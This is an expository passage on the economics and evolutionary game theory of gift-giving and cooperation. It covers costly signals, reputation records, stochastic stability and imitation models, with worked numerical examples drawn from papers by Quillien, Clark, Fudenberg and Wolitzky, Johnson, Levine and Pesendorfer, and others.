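Gifts that open a relationship can be useful even if nobody wants to exploit anyone. *Evolution of conditional and unconditional commitment* (Quillien, 2020) studies two partners who each decide whether to stay for a joint project or walk away. A player who walks away gets a known payoff w. If both stay, each gets a value drawn at random between 0 and 1, which the other cannot see. A player who stays alone gets nothing.

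Doubt can make such a project collapse. Suppose w = 0.3. A player whose value is below 0.3 will leave, so the partner stays with a probability of at most 0.7. Staying is then worthwhile only for values above 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. But if both players use that threshold, each stays with a probability of only 0.57, which raises the threshold to 0.53, then 0.63, then 0.81, and then above 1, so nobody stays. Quillien shows that without communication, this happens whenever w exceeds one quarter.

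A costly gift before the decision can stop the collapse. Someone who plans to walk away gets w whatever the partner does, so they have no reason to pay for a gift. A gift is therefore good evidence that the sender intends to stay. But if you received a gift and sent none, your partner may stay anyway or may have intended to stay only if you sent one too.

Quillien found exactly two stable conventions, and both remove this ambiguity. A gift means that the sender will stay if the partner also sent one (conditional commitment) or that the sender will stay whatever the partner sent (unconditional commitment). If sending a gift lowers the sender's payoff by k, the conditional convention is stable when w < 1 − 2√k and the unconditional one when w < (1 − k)/2. With k = 0.05, the limits are about 0.55 and 0.48, both well above one quarter. With k = 0.25, the conditional convention is never stable,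 but the unconditional one is stable when w < 0.375. In simulations, low values of k also tended to produce conditional commitment and high values unconditional commitment.

Quillien also let the simulated players send free signals. These helped a population escape from a state in which everyone walked away. But when w exceeded one quarter, the signals soon lost their meaning, because nothing penalised players who sent them and then left. Costly gifts evolved even when free signals were available.

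In this model, the gift's value to the recipient makes no difference. Each pair meets only once, so nobody can make a living from collecting gifts, and a player's own choices do not affect whether they receive one. The argument for useless gifts therefore depends on the risk that people will move from partner to partner. Quillien suggests that people may signal with useful gifts because recipients pay more attention to them and givers want their partners to do well.

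### How incurable cheats can help

Ghosh and Ray (1996), in *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows*, found that a population may cooperate because some of its members always cheat. In their model, these players care only about the present. They make it risky to look for a new partner, which gives everyone else a reason to keep the one they have. In a large anonymous population that reshuffles partners every round, the same kind of player destroys giving, because honest people cannot stay with each other.

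The running example shows how this works without any trial period or opening gift. Suppose a share q of the people looking for partners never give. Everyone else gives at the first meeting and stays with a partner who does the same. An honest newcomer's expected payoff V then satisfies

V = 20(1 − q) + q(−1 + 0.9V).

The newcomer finds a lasting partner with probability 1 − q, and otherwise loses 1 and tries again. A serial cheat has an expected payoff of 30(1 − q). Honesty does at least as well when q is between about 0.39 and 0.94. Cheats find victims too easily if there are fewer refusers, and an honest player wastes too many gifts if there are more.

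These shares refer to the pool, where refusers are overrepresented because they never settle with a partner. A pool with 39% refusers corresponds to a population with about 9%. At that level an honest newcomer can expect about 18.2, slightly more than the 18 that a population without refusers achieves with a trial round. The refusers also give a pair its own reason to be cautious, since an untested partner may be one of them.

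Ghosh and Ray report that increasing the number of patient people affects cooperation very differently from making those people more patient, although both changes raise the population's average patience. In the running example, replacing refusers with patient people can push the refusers' share below 9% and make immediate giving impossible. But if γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, a refuser share of less than 1% is enough for immediate giving.

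Anything else that makes life easier for people without a partner can weaken cooperation. Wolitzky cites Rachel Kranton's argument that the growth of markets may have this effect, because people who can easily buy what they need from strangers have less to lose by betraying a partner.

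## Records of past behaviour: what a giver must know about the recipient

In a large population where partners meet only once, a player who refuses to give can still lose future gifts if later partners can look up what the player did. A one-word record, "good" or "bad", can make strangers as willing to give as permanent partners. But whoever keeps the record must know whom a player refused, not just that the player refused.

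### Three types of record

Suppose Ann refuses to give to Ben, who has a bad record because he once refused someone who deserved a gift. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) distinguishes three types of record that Ann might have. A first-order record depends only on her own actions. A second-order record also depends on what her partners did in the same encounters, and an interdependent record depends on her partners' records as well.

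| Type of record | Ann's new entry, mutual version | Ann's new entry, one-way version |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | refused | refused |
| Second-order | refused someone who refused her | refused |
| Interdependent | refused someone with a bad record, who refused her | refused someone with a bad record |

Ann's refusal is justified if the norm tells people not to give to those with bad records. On a first-order record, she looks like someone who refuses out of self-interest. In the mutual version, a second-order record clears her because it shows that Ben refused too. In the one-way version, Ben had no choice to make, so only an interdependent record can show why she refused.

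Clark and colleagues give eBay as an example of a first-order system, because its users cannot see how a trader's earlier partners behaved. On Airbnb, users can also look up the feedback that someone left about earlier partners, which is a form of second-order information.

### A norm with two labels

Kandori proved a folk theorem for populations in which each player carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence. In such a system, as Ahn and Suominen (1999) describe it in *Word-of-Mouth Communication and Community Enforcement*, two partners see each other's labels before they act, and their new labels depend only on their actions and current labels. Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara and Andrew Postlewaite studied the same kind of system in 1995 and called the labels status levels.

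The simplest norm of this kind labels each player good or bad, and everyone starts out good. Good players give to good partners and refuse bad ones, while bad players refuse everyone. A player who refuses a good partner becomes bad for life, but refusing a bad partner leaves a player's label unchanged. We can check whether people would follow this norm in the mutual version with b = 3 and c = 1 by looking at each kind of meeting in turn.

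1. Two good players meet. A refusal would end all future gifts to the refuser, just as it does between two fixed partners who punish permanently, so giving is again better when δ exceeds one third.
2. A good player meets a bad one. The bad player will refuse. A gift would lower the good player's payoff by 1 and bring nothing back, since refusing does no harm to the label.
3. A bad player meets anyone. Nobody will ever give to this player again, so a gift would be a pure loss.

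Above this threshold, the prescribed act is strictly better in every case, for a population of any size, even an infinite one. In the one-way version where a coin toss assigns the roles, the threshold is one half, which is again the same as for two fixed partners.

The punishment need not last for life. Suppose a bad player becomes good again by giving once to a good partner, who refuses to give to the bad player in the meantime. That gift lowers the bad player's payoff by 1 now and brings a gift worth 3 in the next round, so giving is worthwhile under the same condition, δ > 1/3.

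Labels can support much more than equal giving. Dal Bó (2007), in *Social norms, cooperation and inequality*, notes that the earlier proofs covered only societies of two groups, with equal payoffs inside each group. He removes this restriction, and his leading example is a society of one "king" and three "serfs". In the running example, the king takes a gift from every partner and never gives, while the serfs give to everybody. The king receives 3 per round and a serf 1 on average. If any refusal by a serf ended all giving, the serfs would comply whenever δ is at least one half, because refusing would lose them the gifts they receive from each other. A player whose only partner was the king would receive nothing, and so would do better to stop giving.

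### Why a list of refusals is not enough

First-order records are much easier to keep than labels, since nobody has to find out anything about the partner. They run into a difficulty that is peculiar to conditional giving. Let W be the amount by which a record of giving, instead of refusing, raises a player's future payoff, valued today. A player gives to a good partner only if

W ≥ c,

and refuses a bad partner only if

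W ≤ c.

With first-order records, W is the same in both encounters because the new entry does not depend on who the partner was. Both conditions can therefore hold only if W equals c, in which case the player is indifferent between the two choices.

Suppose δ = 0.9 and people are supposed to give only when both partners have spotless records. Ann, whose record is spotless, meets Ben, whose record is not. Refusing him would save her 1 but spoil her spotless record, which is worth 18 to her in future exchanges, so she gives. Everyone else with a spotless record does the same, and Ben's bad record does him no harm. Image scoring, a well-known rule in biology that raises a player's score for each gift, has the same weakness.

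The difficulty depends on two quantities that are equal in the gift-giving game but can differ in a general prisoner's dilemma. Let g be the gain from refusing a partner who gives, and ℓ the loss from giving to a partner who refuses, both in units of the payoff from mutual giving. Wolitzky explains that in the general game W must be at least g and at most ℓ, so incentives can be strict whenever g is smaller than ℓ. In the gift-giving game, g and ℓ both equal c/(b − c), or one half in the running example. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, call this a "knife-edge case" that hides how much depends on how g compares with ℓ.

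Celiktemur (2011), in *Micro Theory Reading Group*, a set of lecture slides, gives the exact range in which the spotless-record rule is a strict equilibrium:

g/(1 + g) < δ < ℓ/(1 + ℓ).

If δ is below the lower limit, players are too impatient to give to anyone, and if it is above the upper limit, they want to protect their own records so much that they give to refusers. In the gift-giving game both limits equal c/b, so no value of δ lies between them.

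A gap can open between g and ℓ if giving costs slightly less when the partner gives too. Mobbing a predator, for example, is less dangerous for each animal when others join in. Suppose a gift costs 1 when the partner refuses but 0.9 when the partner gives. Then g is about 0.43 and ℓ about 0.48. According to Clark and colleagues' 2021 results, first-order records can sustain almost universal giving in this game if lives are long and errors rare. But the strategies are elaborate, because they space out punishment as Ellison's do. The 2019 paper examined the much simpler rule of treating people as good until they have a certain number of refusals on record. That rule requires g < ℓ/(1 + ℓ). In this example, a gift to a fellow giver would have to cost less than about 0.70, and even then only about 30% of players could be givers in the long run.

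### Giving that rests on indifference

Exact indifference does not make giving impossible. Takahashi (2010), in *Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play*, constructed equilibria in which players are indifferent between giving and refusing after every possible history. In the gift-giving game, a record of the last round is enough. Everybody gives to a partner who gave last time, and gives with probability p to one who refused. A refusal then saves c today and reduces the chance of a gift tomorrow by 1 − p, so players are indifferent if

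δb(1 − p) = c.

At δ = 0.9 in the running example, p is about 0.63. No player gains by breaking the rule, and if everyone follows it, everyone gives. Giving also recovers quickly from shocks. If a shock halved the amount of giving, it would recover to about 81% in the next round and 93% in the one after. Celiktemur describes another family of Takahashi's equilibria in which giving stays at whatever level the shock left it.

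Nobody gains by following such a rule, so unconditional givers can spread by chance, as they can under the punishing rule between fixed partners. A player who is indifferent about how to respond to a partner's record also has no reason to look it up. Awaya (2014), in *Community enforcement with observation costs*, shows that Takahashi's result therefore fails if looking up a partner's past costs even a tiny amount, though letting partners talk can restore it.

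Clark and colleagues proved in 2021 that, with first-order records, the only strict equilibrium of the gift-giving game is for everyone always to refuse. With such records, neither the cost of giving nor its future benefit to the giver depends on the recipient's record. Strict incentives rule out the case where the two are equal, so a player with a given record must either give to everybody or refuse everybody. The way others treat a player therefore does not depend on that player's record, and refusing is always better because it avoids the cost of giving.

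Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Observations on Cooperation*, reached a similar conclusion by adding a few committed players, who follow fixed rules regardless of payoff. Each player privately sees a small random sample of the partner's past actions. When g exceeds ℓ, the only robust outcome is that everyone else refuses. When g is smaller than ℓ and players see at least two actions, they sustain giving by giving if they see no refusals, sometimes refusing if they see exactly one, and refusing if they see two or more. This pattern is also one of many equilibria in the gift-giving game, but only universal refusal is evolutionarily stable there.

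Indifference can nevertheless make giving more robust to certain disturbances. Dilmé (2014), in a working paper also called *Cooperation in Large Societies*, studied the one-way version in a finite population where players know only their own past. A player who has just been helped or refused treats the next recipient the same way if chosen as the next giver. One refusal leads to about one further refusal at a time, whereas refusals multiply under a contagion strategy. Giving can therefore survive a few people who never help, although it is then no longer universal.

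The drawback is that a refusal that does not multiply takes a long time to come back to the person who started it. In the running example, Dilmé's condition for such an equilibrium is N ≤ 1/(1 − δ), so ten players need a δ of at least 0.9 and a thousand need at least 0.999. The total number of people who never help also matters, not only their share. The mechanism therefore fails in a large society where a fixed percentage of people never help, in line with Sugaya and Wolitzky's impossibility theorem.

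### Recording the context of a refusal

In the mutual version, a second-order record removes the need for indifference because the consequences of a refusal can depend on what the partner did. Refusing a giver ruins a player's standing but refusing a refuser does not, so both parts of the norm, giving to good partners and refusing bad ones, are strictly better than the alternatives.

Clark and colleagues showed that this still works when records contain errors, as long as the punishment is temporary. Suppose one round in a hundred wrongly puts a good player in bad standing for life. If people live for ten rounds on average, about 8% of them are in bad standing at any time. If they live for a thousand rounds, 91% are, and almost all giving has stopped. Clark and colleagues instead let players return to good standing after a fixed number of rounds in which both partners refuse. In the running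 example, one such round is enough to deter patient players from refusing, since they lose 2 in that round and gained only 1 from the original refusal. About 1% of the population is then in bad standing. As lives become long and errors rare, the share of giving approaches 100%.

Under the general rule, a good player who gives and gets nothing back also falls into bad standing, because a second-order record cannot show whether the partner cheated or was someone the player should have refused. The gift-giving game permits a gentler rule, under which only those who refuse a giver lose their standing. Players already lose by giving to someone who will refuse, so the rule doesn't need to punish them for it.

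Both rules assume that somebody keeps a complete record. Heller and Mohlin also examined the case where players see only a few of a partner's past encounters, and learn only whether both sides gave in each. Players are deterred from refusing only if a refusal provokes, on average, at least c/b refusals in return. But the victim's history contains the same failed encounter, so the victim will suffer just as many. Each refusal therefore provokes about 2c/b further refusals. In the running example this is two thirds, so refusals die out. If a gift cost 2 instead of 1, it would be four thirds, and refusals would multiply until hardly anyone gave. Giving therefore survives only if b is more than twice c. Heller and Mohlin found that the same limit applies, for a different reason, if players see exactly what each side did.

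Players can do better when they see less of their partner's past. If they see only how their partner treated people who gave, giving can survive for any b greater than c. A player's record then omits how they treated people who refused to give, so they can refuse to give to those people without damaging their own record.

Another solution is to let people punish in a way that cannot be mistaken for cheating. Suppose either partner in the mutual version can call off the encounter, which leaves both with less than they would get from mutual giving. Nobody wants to do this to a partner who is about to give, so a record of having walked away is no sign of selfishness. Clark and colleagues show that first-order records are then enough. They relate this to a dispute about human evolution, in which some researchers hold that people sustain cooperation by punishing cheats and others that people simply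 avoid them. The result favours avoidance where it is possible. Walking away does not help in the one-way version, because a giver who does so has simply refused to give.

### Why the one-way game needs the recipient's record

In the one-way game, only the giver acts, so a second-order record contains only the giver's own actions and nothing the recipient did that could explain a refusal. W must therefore again equal c. To explain a refusal, the record keeper must know the recipient's label.

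A related problem arises in the mutual version if one partner can act first. Suppose Ben has bad standing and gives to Ann before she decides. Under second-order records, refusing him would look like cheating a giver, so Ann gives too. She treats him as she would a player in good standing, so bad standing no longer deters anyone. Clark and colleagues found that in such cases neither first-order nor second-order records can support any giving in a strict equilibrium, but interdependent records work regardless of the order of moves.

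A giver needs to know more than the recipient's past actions. To judge Ann for refusing to give to Ben, the giver must know whether Ben deserved it. If Ben had earlier refused Carl, the giver must also know whether Carl deserved that, and so on back through everybody's partners. Clark and colleagues raised this objection in 2019 to all theories that rely on social standing, and doubted that many societies have so much information.

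A label sums up Ben's entire history in one word, so nobody has to trace the whole chain. To update Ann's label, the record keeper needs only her action and Ben's current label. But this requires a record keeper who has kept all the labels up to date and whom people believe. Ahn and Suominen mention credit bureaus and the judges of medieval trade fairs as institutions that did this.

### When partners see the record only sometimes

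Even a perfect record helps little if few people consult it. Suppose a player in the mutual version sees the partner's label with probability q in each encounter. If players cannot see a partner's label, they treat the partner as good. The record keeper knows all the labels, so a justified refusal still does not harm the refuser's label.

A player who always gives to good partners receives (b − c)/(1 − δ) in total. A player who starts refusing gets b now. In every later round, the next partner gives only if the bad label stays hidden, which happens with probability 1 − q. Giving is at least as good if

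(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b + δ(1 − q)b/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives b − c ≥ b − δqb, and hence

δq ≥ c/b.

A player who gives a gift gives up c today. The gift determines whether the player receives b or nothing tomorrow, but only if tomorrow's partner checks the player's record. The condition holds whether a bad label lasts for life or only until the player gives again.

In the running example, players who always see the label give if δ is at least one third. If they see it three quarters of the time, δ must be at least 0.44, and if they see it half the time, 0.67. If they see it less than a third of the time, no amount of patience is enough. At δ = 0.9, partners must see the label in at least 37% of encounters, or 74% if a gift costs 2. The requirement is stricter than when a refusal has a 50% chance of becoming permanently known, because here a labelled refuser still gets gifts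 from partners who don't see the label.

Givers could instead refuse everyone whose label they cannot see. Refusers would then get nothing, and patient players would give however small q, the chance of seeing a label, was. But good players would lose a share 1 − q of all gifts. The record keeper would also have to know what each giver had seen, or a giver could refuse a good partner and claim that the label was hidden.

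Word of mouth can replace a central record if people have enough contacts. In Ahn and Suominen's model, buyers observe some of each other's trades and warn each other about sellers who supply poor quality. The number of trades each buyer must observe grows only with the square root of the population, so in a population a hundred times larger, each buyer must observe about ten times as many trades. Justified refusals are not a problem in this model, because no buyer wants to buy from a seller who cheats.

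Ahn and Suominen show that when buyers must pay for information about sellers, some sellers in a large market must supply poor quality in any equilibrium. If every seller were honest, no buyer would pay to check, and sellers could then cheat safely. The same problem arises in gift-giving. If 1% of the population has bad labels and a gift costs 1, looking up a partner's label saves a giver only 0.01 on average.

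### How long to remember

A longer and more detailed memory is not always better. Wolitzky's survey describes a model by V. Bhaskar and Caroline Thomas in which lenders decide whether to make a loan and borrowers then decide whether to repay it. Suppose lenders can see exactly when a borrower defaulted during the last ten periods. A borrower whose only default was ten periods ago will have a clean record next period, and so has a good reason to repay now. Lenders are therefore willing to lend to them, so the punishment lasts only nine periods. The same reasoning applies to a default nine periods ago, then eight, until no punishment is left.

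Lending recovers if lenders learn only whether a borrower has defaulted in the last ten periods. Lenders then cannot tell the few defaulters who are about to regain a clean record from the many who are not, so they refuse to lend to any of them. Bhaskar and Thomas thus give a reason for credit reports to leave out the dates of defaults.

Whether a community should sometimes wipe records clean depends on how people acquire bad ones. Li and Lukyanov (2025), in *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (earlier version titled *Intergroup cooperation and reputation for honesty in an OLG framework*), examine a prisoner's dilemma in which each player has two encounters, one when young and one when old. A player who cheats a cooperating partner carries a stigma into the second encounter. Some players are honest and cooperate with anyone who has no stigma. The rest always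 cheat when old, since they have no future left, and cooperate when young only to keep a clean record they can exploit later. These players differ in how much they lose if a partner cheats them.

Suppose each player gets a payoff of 1 when both cooperate, a player who cheats a cooperator gets 1.5, and the losses of those who are cheated are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If 30% of players are honest, none of the others cooperate when young. With 40% honest, about one in six of the others does, and with 50%, all of them do. If half the population is honest but the stigma disappears by chance in one case out of five, the share of the others who cooperate when young falls from 100% to 25%. Li and Lukyanov prove that clearing records at random never increases cooperation in their model.

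This is consistent with the finding that punishment must end when records contain errors. Li and Lukyanov assume that records are always correct, so clearing them helps only the guilty. When records contain errors, many people with bad records are innocent, and the number of good partners would shrink if bad records were never cleared.

Li and Lukyanov also report that when the gain from cheating is very large, having more honest people can reduce cooperation, because the young have more honest partners to exploit. This result is less convincing because there are several equilibria in that case, and the one in which more honesty reduces cooperation is unstable, at least when losses are evenly spread. If people expected slightly more cooperation than occurs in that equilibrium, their best response would be to cooperate even more.

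Forgiveness does the most damage when players can grant it to themselves, as in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024), where they can erase entries from their own first-order records. If at least one partner gives up no more by cooperating when the other cooperates than when the other refuses, nobody cooperates in any equilibrium that survives small private differences in payoffs, however long players live. The gift-giving game meets this condition because giving always reduces the giver's payoff by c. Some cooperation is possible in games where refusing is more tempting against a cooperator than against a refuser, but only if players' expected lifespans are neither too short nor too long.

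## Which giving norm survives in the long run

With suitable records, patient players can give equally, pay tribute to a king, or never give. All of these are equilibria, so the theory of records does not predict which norm a population will have. One way to narrow the choice is to ask which norm best withstands mistakes. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob developed this idea in 1993, as did H. Peyton Young in the same issue of *Econometrica*. In their models, players adapt to each other's behaviour but occasionally err, and enough errors at once can tip the population from one norm into another. If there are two norms, the one that takes more errors to leave is stochastically stable, so it prevails in the long run when errors are rare.

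### Counting errors

A simple count shows how the method applies to giving. It is only an illustration, not a proof from the literature. Suppose a share p of the population follows a norm of giving to people in good standing, and the rest never give. A player who gives loses c now. In the next round, that player meets a follower with probability p and then receives b, whereas someone who refused receives nothing. Giving therefore pays when

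pb > c.

In a population where nobody gives, a lone giver loses c, so nobody wants to start. Errors must first turn a share c/b of the players into followers. Where everybody gives, errors must turn a share 1 − c/b into refusers before the others want to stop. Giving is therefore the harder norm to leave if

1 − c/b > c/b,

or b > 2c.

The number of errors needed to start or end giving matters because many errors rarely happen in the same round. Take ten players with b = 3 and c = 1, each of whom makes the less profitable choice by mistake one time in ten. Giving starts only when at least four players err in the same round, which happens once in 78 rounds on average. It ends only when at least seven do, which happens about once in 110,000 rounds. The population therefore gives more than 99.9% of the time. If the error rate falls to 1%, both waits become far longer, and the ratio between them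 rises from about 1,400 to 1.7 million.

When b > 2c, giving is the better choice for someone who expects half of the others to follow the norm. Game theorists call such a norm risk-dominant. A norm can fail this test even if everybody would be better off under it. With b = 1.8 and c = 1, universal giving brings each player 0.8 per round and universal refusal brings nothing. But errors end giving more easily than they start it, so in the long run people hardly ever give.

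The requirement is stricter when players are impatient or records are hard to see. Suppose partners see a player's record with probability q and treat anyone whose record they cannot see as in good standing. A gift then adds only δqpb to the giver's expected future payoff, and giving prevails only if b > 2c/(δq). With δ = 0.9 and records visible three quarters of the time, b must exceed 2.96c, which the running example, with b = 3c, barely satisfies.

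### Overlapping generations with a choice of records

Johnson, Levine and Pesendorfer applied stochastic stability to a richer model in *Evolution and information in a gift-giving game*. In this model, overlapping generations of players meet at random and may consult information systems to learn about their opponents' past behaviour. Their own behaviour changes through learning and evolution.

Overlapping generations make information about the past especially important. In the simplest model, each person lives for two rounds and can give only when young and receive only when old. The recipient dies before they can return the gift, so direct reciprocity is impossible. A young person has a reason to give only if the next generation will find out and respond.

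In the long run, giving disappears if b is below 2c and survives if b is above 4c. When giving survives, evolution also selects a single information system to support it.

The folk theorem is more permissive, because sufficiently patient players with suitable records can sustain giving whenever b exceeds c. Suppose a favour takes an hour of the giver's time. A norm of doing such favours can be an equilibrium if each one saves the recipient an hour and a half, but it will not last. It will last if each one saves the recipient five hours. In the running example, the gift is worth three times its cost, which falls between the two thresholds.

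The project began with Johnson, Levine and Pesendorfer's *Evolution and Information in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (1998), which built on Kandori's result that simple labels can support almost any outcome among strangers. They found that there is no cooperation if the benefit of future cooperation is too small, and that only cooperation survives in the very long run if the benefit is large. The gift-giving version defined "too small" and "large" numerically, with the multiples two and four.

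Kevin Hasker later returned to the gift-giving model in the note *Using the Emergent Seed to Completely Characterize 'Evolution and Information'* (2005). Judging by its title, the note characterises the model completely, which would include the cases between the two thresholds. His "emergent seed" is a general tool for models of stochastic evolution, and in 2014 he also used it to derive formulas for how long a population takes to change.

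### What a surviving record has to show

A small model, again an illustration and not Johnson, Levine and Pesendorfer's proof, helps explain why some information systems survive and others do not. Each person lives for two rounds, as in the simplest overlapping-generations model, and carries a green or red flag when old. The norm is to give to people with green flags and refuse people with red ones. A gift register, a first-order record, depends only on whether the young person gave. A conduct register, an interdependent record, also depends on the recipient's flag.

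| What the young person did | Flag from the gift register | Flag from the conduct register |
|---|---|---|
| Gave to a green flag | green | green |
| Refused a green flag | red | red |
| Gave to a red flag | green | red |
| Refused a red flag | red | green |

The gift register cannot support lasting giving because, as is usual with first-order records, young people give even to people with red flags in order to earn a green one. Once they do, a red flag no longer harms its holder, so refusing to give becomes the best choice. The population moves from the norm to unconditional giving and then to universal refusal, even without further errors.

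Under the conduct register, the norm is a strict equilibrium. A young person who meets a green flag gets 2 by giving and 0 by refusing, and one who meets a red flag gets 3 by refusing and −1 by giving. So only errors can end the norm, and we can count how many it takes.

Contrarians, who give to people with red flags and refuse those with green ones, threaten this norm more than people who never give. They do twice as much damage because they reward refusal as well as withholding the reward for giving. If a share r of the population never gives, a young person who meets someone with a green flag expects 3(1 − r) − 1 from giving and 0 from refusing, so giving is the worse choice when r exceeds two thirds. If a share q are contrarians instead, the young person expects 3(1 − q) − 1 from giving and 3q from refusing, so giving is the worse choice when q exceeds one third.

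In general, ending giving takes a share (b − c)/2b of contrarians, and starting it still takes a share c/b of followers. Giving is therefore harder to end than to start only if b > 3c. The simple count put this threshold at 2c because it included only one kind of mistake. In the running example, starting and ending the norm each take a third of the population, so this version of the model favours neither outcome. At b = 5, starting it takes a fifth and ending it takes two fifths.

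This count rules out the gift register but leaves more than one of the others. Under a more lenient register, for example, people who give to people with red flags could receive green flags. The norm would still be a strict equilibrium, and the same numbers of errors would start and end it. Johnson, Levine and Pesendorfer's result is stronger because it selects a single system.

Information systems also compete much as languages do, because a clean record is useful only if later partners consult the system that contains it. Someone with a green flag in a system that a share p of the population consults can expect pb from it, regardless of the system's other qualities. If two systems differed only in the names of their labels, symmetry would make them equally likely to survive. So a uniquely selected system must differ from its rivals in what it records or how it uses that information.

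### Copying successful people

*The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation* (Levine and Pesendorfer, 1999) uses a related model that changes both how strategies spread and what players know about each other. In this model, any gift that benefits the recipient more than it hurts the giver can support giving in the long run.

In each period, one randomly chosen player may change strategy. Usually this player adopts the best-performing strategy already in use. Occasionally the player copies a random person, however badly that person is doing. Very rarely, the player picks a strategy at random from all possible ones, including those nobody uses. Levine and Pesendorfer call this innovation and assume it is much less likely than random imitation.

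As a result, everybody follows the same strategy almost all the time. Copying alone can make a mixed population uniform, and a uniform population stays that way until somebody innovates. Comparing strategies two at a time is then often enough to find the long-run outcome. One strategy beats another if it earns more whenever only those two are present and at least half the population uses it. A strategy that beats every other strategy "beats the field", and in a large enough population it is the only one that survives in the long run. This is because moving from it to a rival takes one innovation and random imitation by more than half the population, whereas moving back takes one innovation and fewer imitations.

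Players in this model receive a signal about their partner's strategy before they act. Levine and Pesendorfer think of strategies as rules of thumb that people use in many situations and cannot easily change for a single encounter. Others may recognise a person's rule from earlier behaviour, language or gestures. Such a signal can reveal more than a record of past acts, because two people who have always given may follow different rules, one giving to everybody and the other only to people who deserve it.

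### Why strategies that recognise themselves win

Suppose players can tell with certainty whether a partner uses the same strategy as they do. A self-recognising strategy gives to partners who use it and refuses everyone else. In the mutual version of the running example, self-recognisers earn 2 when they meet each other and 0 when they meet people who never give. People who never give always earn 0, while self-recognisers earn 1 on average if each group makes up half the population.

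No other strategy can do better when self-recognisers' share of the population, α, is at least one half. Self-recognisers earn 2 when they meet each other and never less than 0 against anyone else, so they average at least 2α. Rivals get no gifts from self-recognisers and can average at most 2 among themselves, so they average at most 2(1 − α), which is no more than 2α when α is at least one half.

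Self-recognisers can also spread from very small numbers. In a population of 100 refusers, a single player who becomes a self-recogniser has nobody to exchange gifts with. If one other player copies the first by chance, the two earn more than everyone else, and the rest have a reason to copy them. For refusers to take over a population of 100 self-recognisers, one player must start refusing everyone and 98 others must copy a refuser by chance, because any two remaining self-recognisers still earn more than the refusers. This argument holds whenever b is larger than c, whatever their ratio.

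Two groups may follow the same self-recognising strategy but differ in some detail, such as a greeting, so that each treats the other as outsiders. When the groups are equally large, they earn the same. Levine and Pesendorfer expect a population to switch occasionally from one version of the strategy to another, with a short period of conflict during the switch. In the gift-giving game, people can act against outsiders only by refusing to give, but in games with more options they choose the act that puts outsiders at the greatest relative disadvantage.

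The assumption that innovation is rare also removes some odd threats to the self-recognising strategy. One comes from a strategy that gives to unconditional refusers and refuses self-recognisers. If half the population used it and half were self-recognisers, an unconditional refuser would earn 1.5 and a self-recogniser 1. Under the usual definition of a best response, this mixture counts against the self-recognising strategy. But people have no reason to keep a strategy whose only effect is to help refusers, and in the imitation model it dies out before enough others discover that refusing would earn more.

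### What happens when signals are poor

Signals that are sometimes wrong bring back a threshold for b. Suppose players see "same" or "different" and each signal is correct with probability s. Half the population gives whenever the signal is "same", and the other half never gives. Both groups send equally reliable signals. Givers receive more gifts because they look like fellow givers more often, and this advantage is worth (2s − 1)b/2 per encounter. They give in half of their encounters on average, which costs c/2. Giving therefore wins if

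(2s − 1)b > c.

In the running example, signals must be correct more than two thirds of the time. If b is only 1.1, they must be correct more than about 95% of the time.

The condition for giving to be an equilibrium is weaker than the condition for it to survive in the long run. If everyone gives when the signal is "same", each player earns 2s on average, while someone who never gives earns 3(1 − s), so following the rule is worthwhile when s is at least 0.6. When s is between 0.6 and two thirds, a norm of giving can hold but will not survive competition from refusers. This gap resembles the one between the folk theorem and Johnson, Levine and Pesendorfer's result.

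The gap exists because the long-run test is a contest between equally large groups. When giving wins, nearly everybody uses the same strategy, so the signal "different" is almost always a mistake. People still refuse to give when they see it because, according to Levine and Pesendorfer, they respond to signals as if half the population used another strategy. At s = 0.9, one intended gift in ten is lost and the average payoff falls from 2 to 1.8.

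Poor signals can do more damage if players can harm each other. Suppose players can also give up 0.3 to make a partner lose 3. In the imitation model, the winning strategy harms anyone who appears different if (2s − 1) × 3 exceeds 0.3, that is, if s exceeds 0.55. This threshold is lower than the one for giving because players give up less to harm someone.

| Share of signals that are correct | Average payoff if players can give or refuse | Average payoff if they can also harm |
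|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0 | −1.32 |
| 70% | 1.40 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 1.80 | 1.47 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With signals that are right 60% of the time, nobody gives, but people still harm those who appear different. Everyone would be better off with signals that carried no information. Levine and Pesendorfer (2005), in slides titled *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation*, called a similar example of their own "a significant non-monotonicity". According to the abstract of the published version, which has the same title (2007), long-run outcomes are more efficient the more accurate the information is. In the table this is true when players can only give or refuse, but not when they can also harm others at little loss to themselves.

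Levine and Pesendorfer show that giving also disappears if refusers can pass as givers. Such refusers receive as many gifts as real givers but never give any, so they earn more whatever the makeup of the population. The results therefore depend on signals that are hard to fake, such as blushing when lying, an example Levine and Pesendorfer take from the economist Robert Frank. Their slides add that a good lie takes effort to construct, which also makes deception harder.

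Levine and Pesendorfer also suggest that their model could describe the evolution of preferences. Players would inherit preferences instead of copying strategies, and the most successful types would have the most offspring. The same process would then make people altruistic towards those who share their preferences and spiteful towards those who don't.

### Which mistakes people make

Counting errors identifies the most durable norm only if all errors are about equally likely. James Bergin and Barton Lipman challenged this premise in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (1996). Levine and Pesendorfer summarise the result as showing that the relative probabilities of different kinds of errors can make an enormous difference to the long-run outcome. A population can spend most of its time under a norm that takes fewer errors to leave if errors are sufficiently rarer under that norm.

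This can happen in the group of ten. Suppose each player errs one time in ten when everyone gives, but only one time in a hundred when nobody does. It still takes seven errors to end giving and four to start it. But seven players now err in the same round about once in 110,000 rounds when everyone gives, while four do so only about once in 500,000 when nobody gives. The population therefore spends about 82% of its time without gifts, even though it takes more errors to end giving than to start it.

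Such a difference in error rates is plausible because people who mean to give may forget or be short of money, while people in a community without gifts seldom give by accident. But experimentation could have the opposite effect, for example if people without a norm of giving deliberately try one out. Which norm survives then depends on facts about people that the ratio of b to c does not include.

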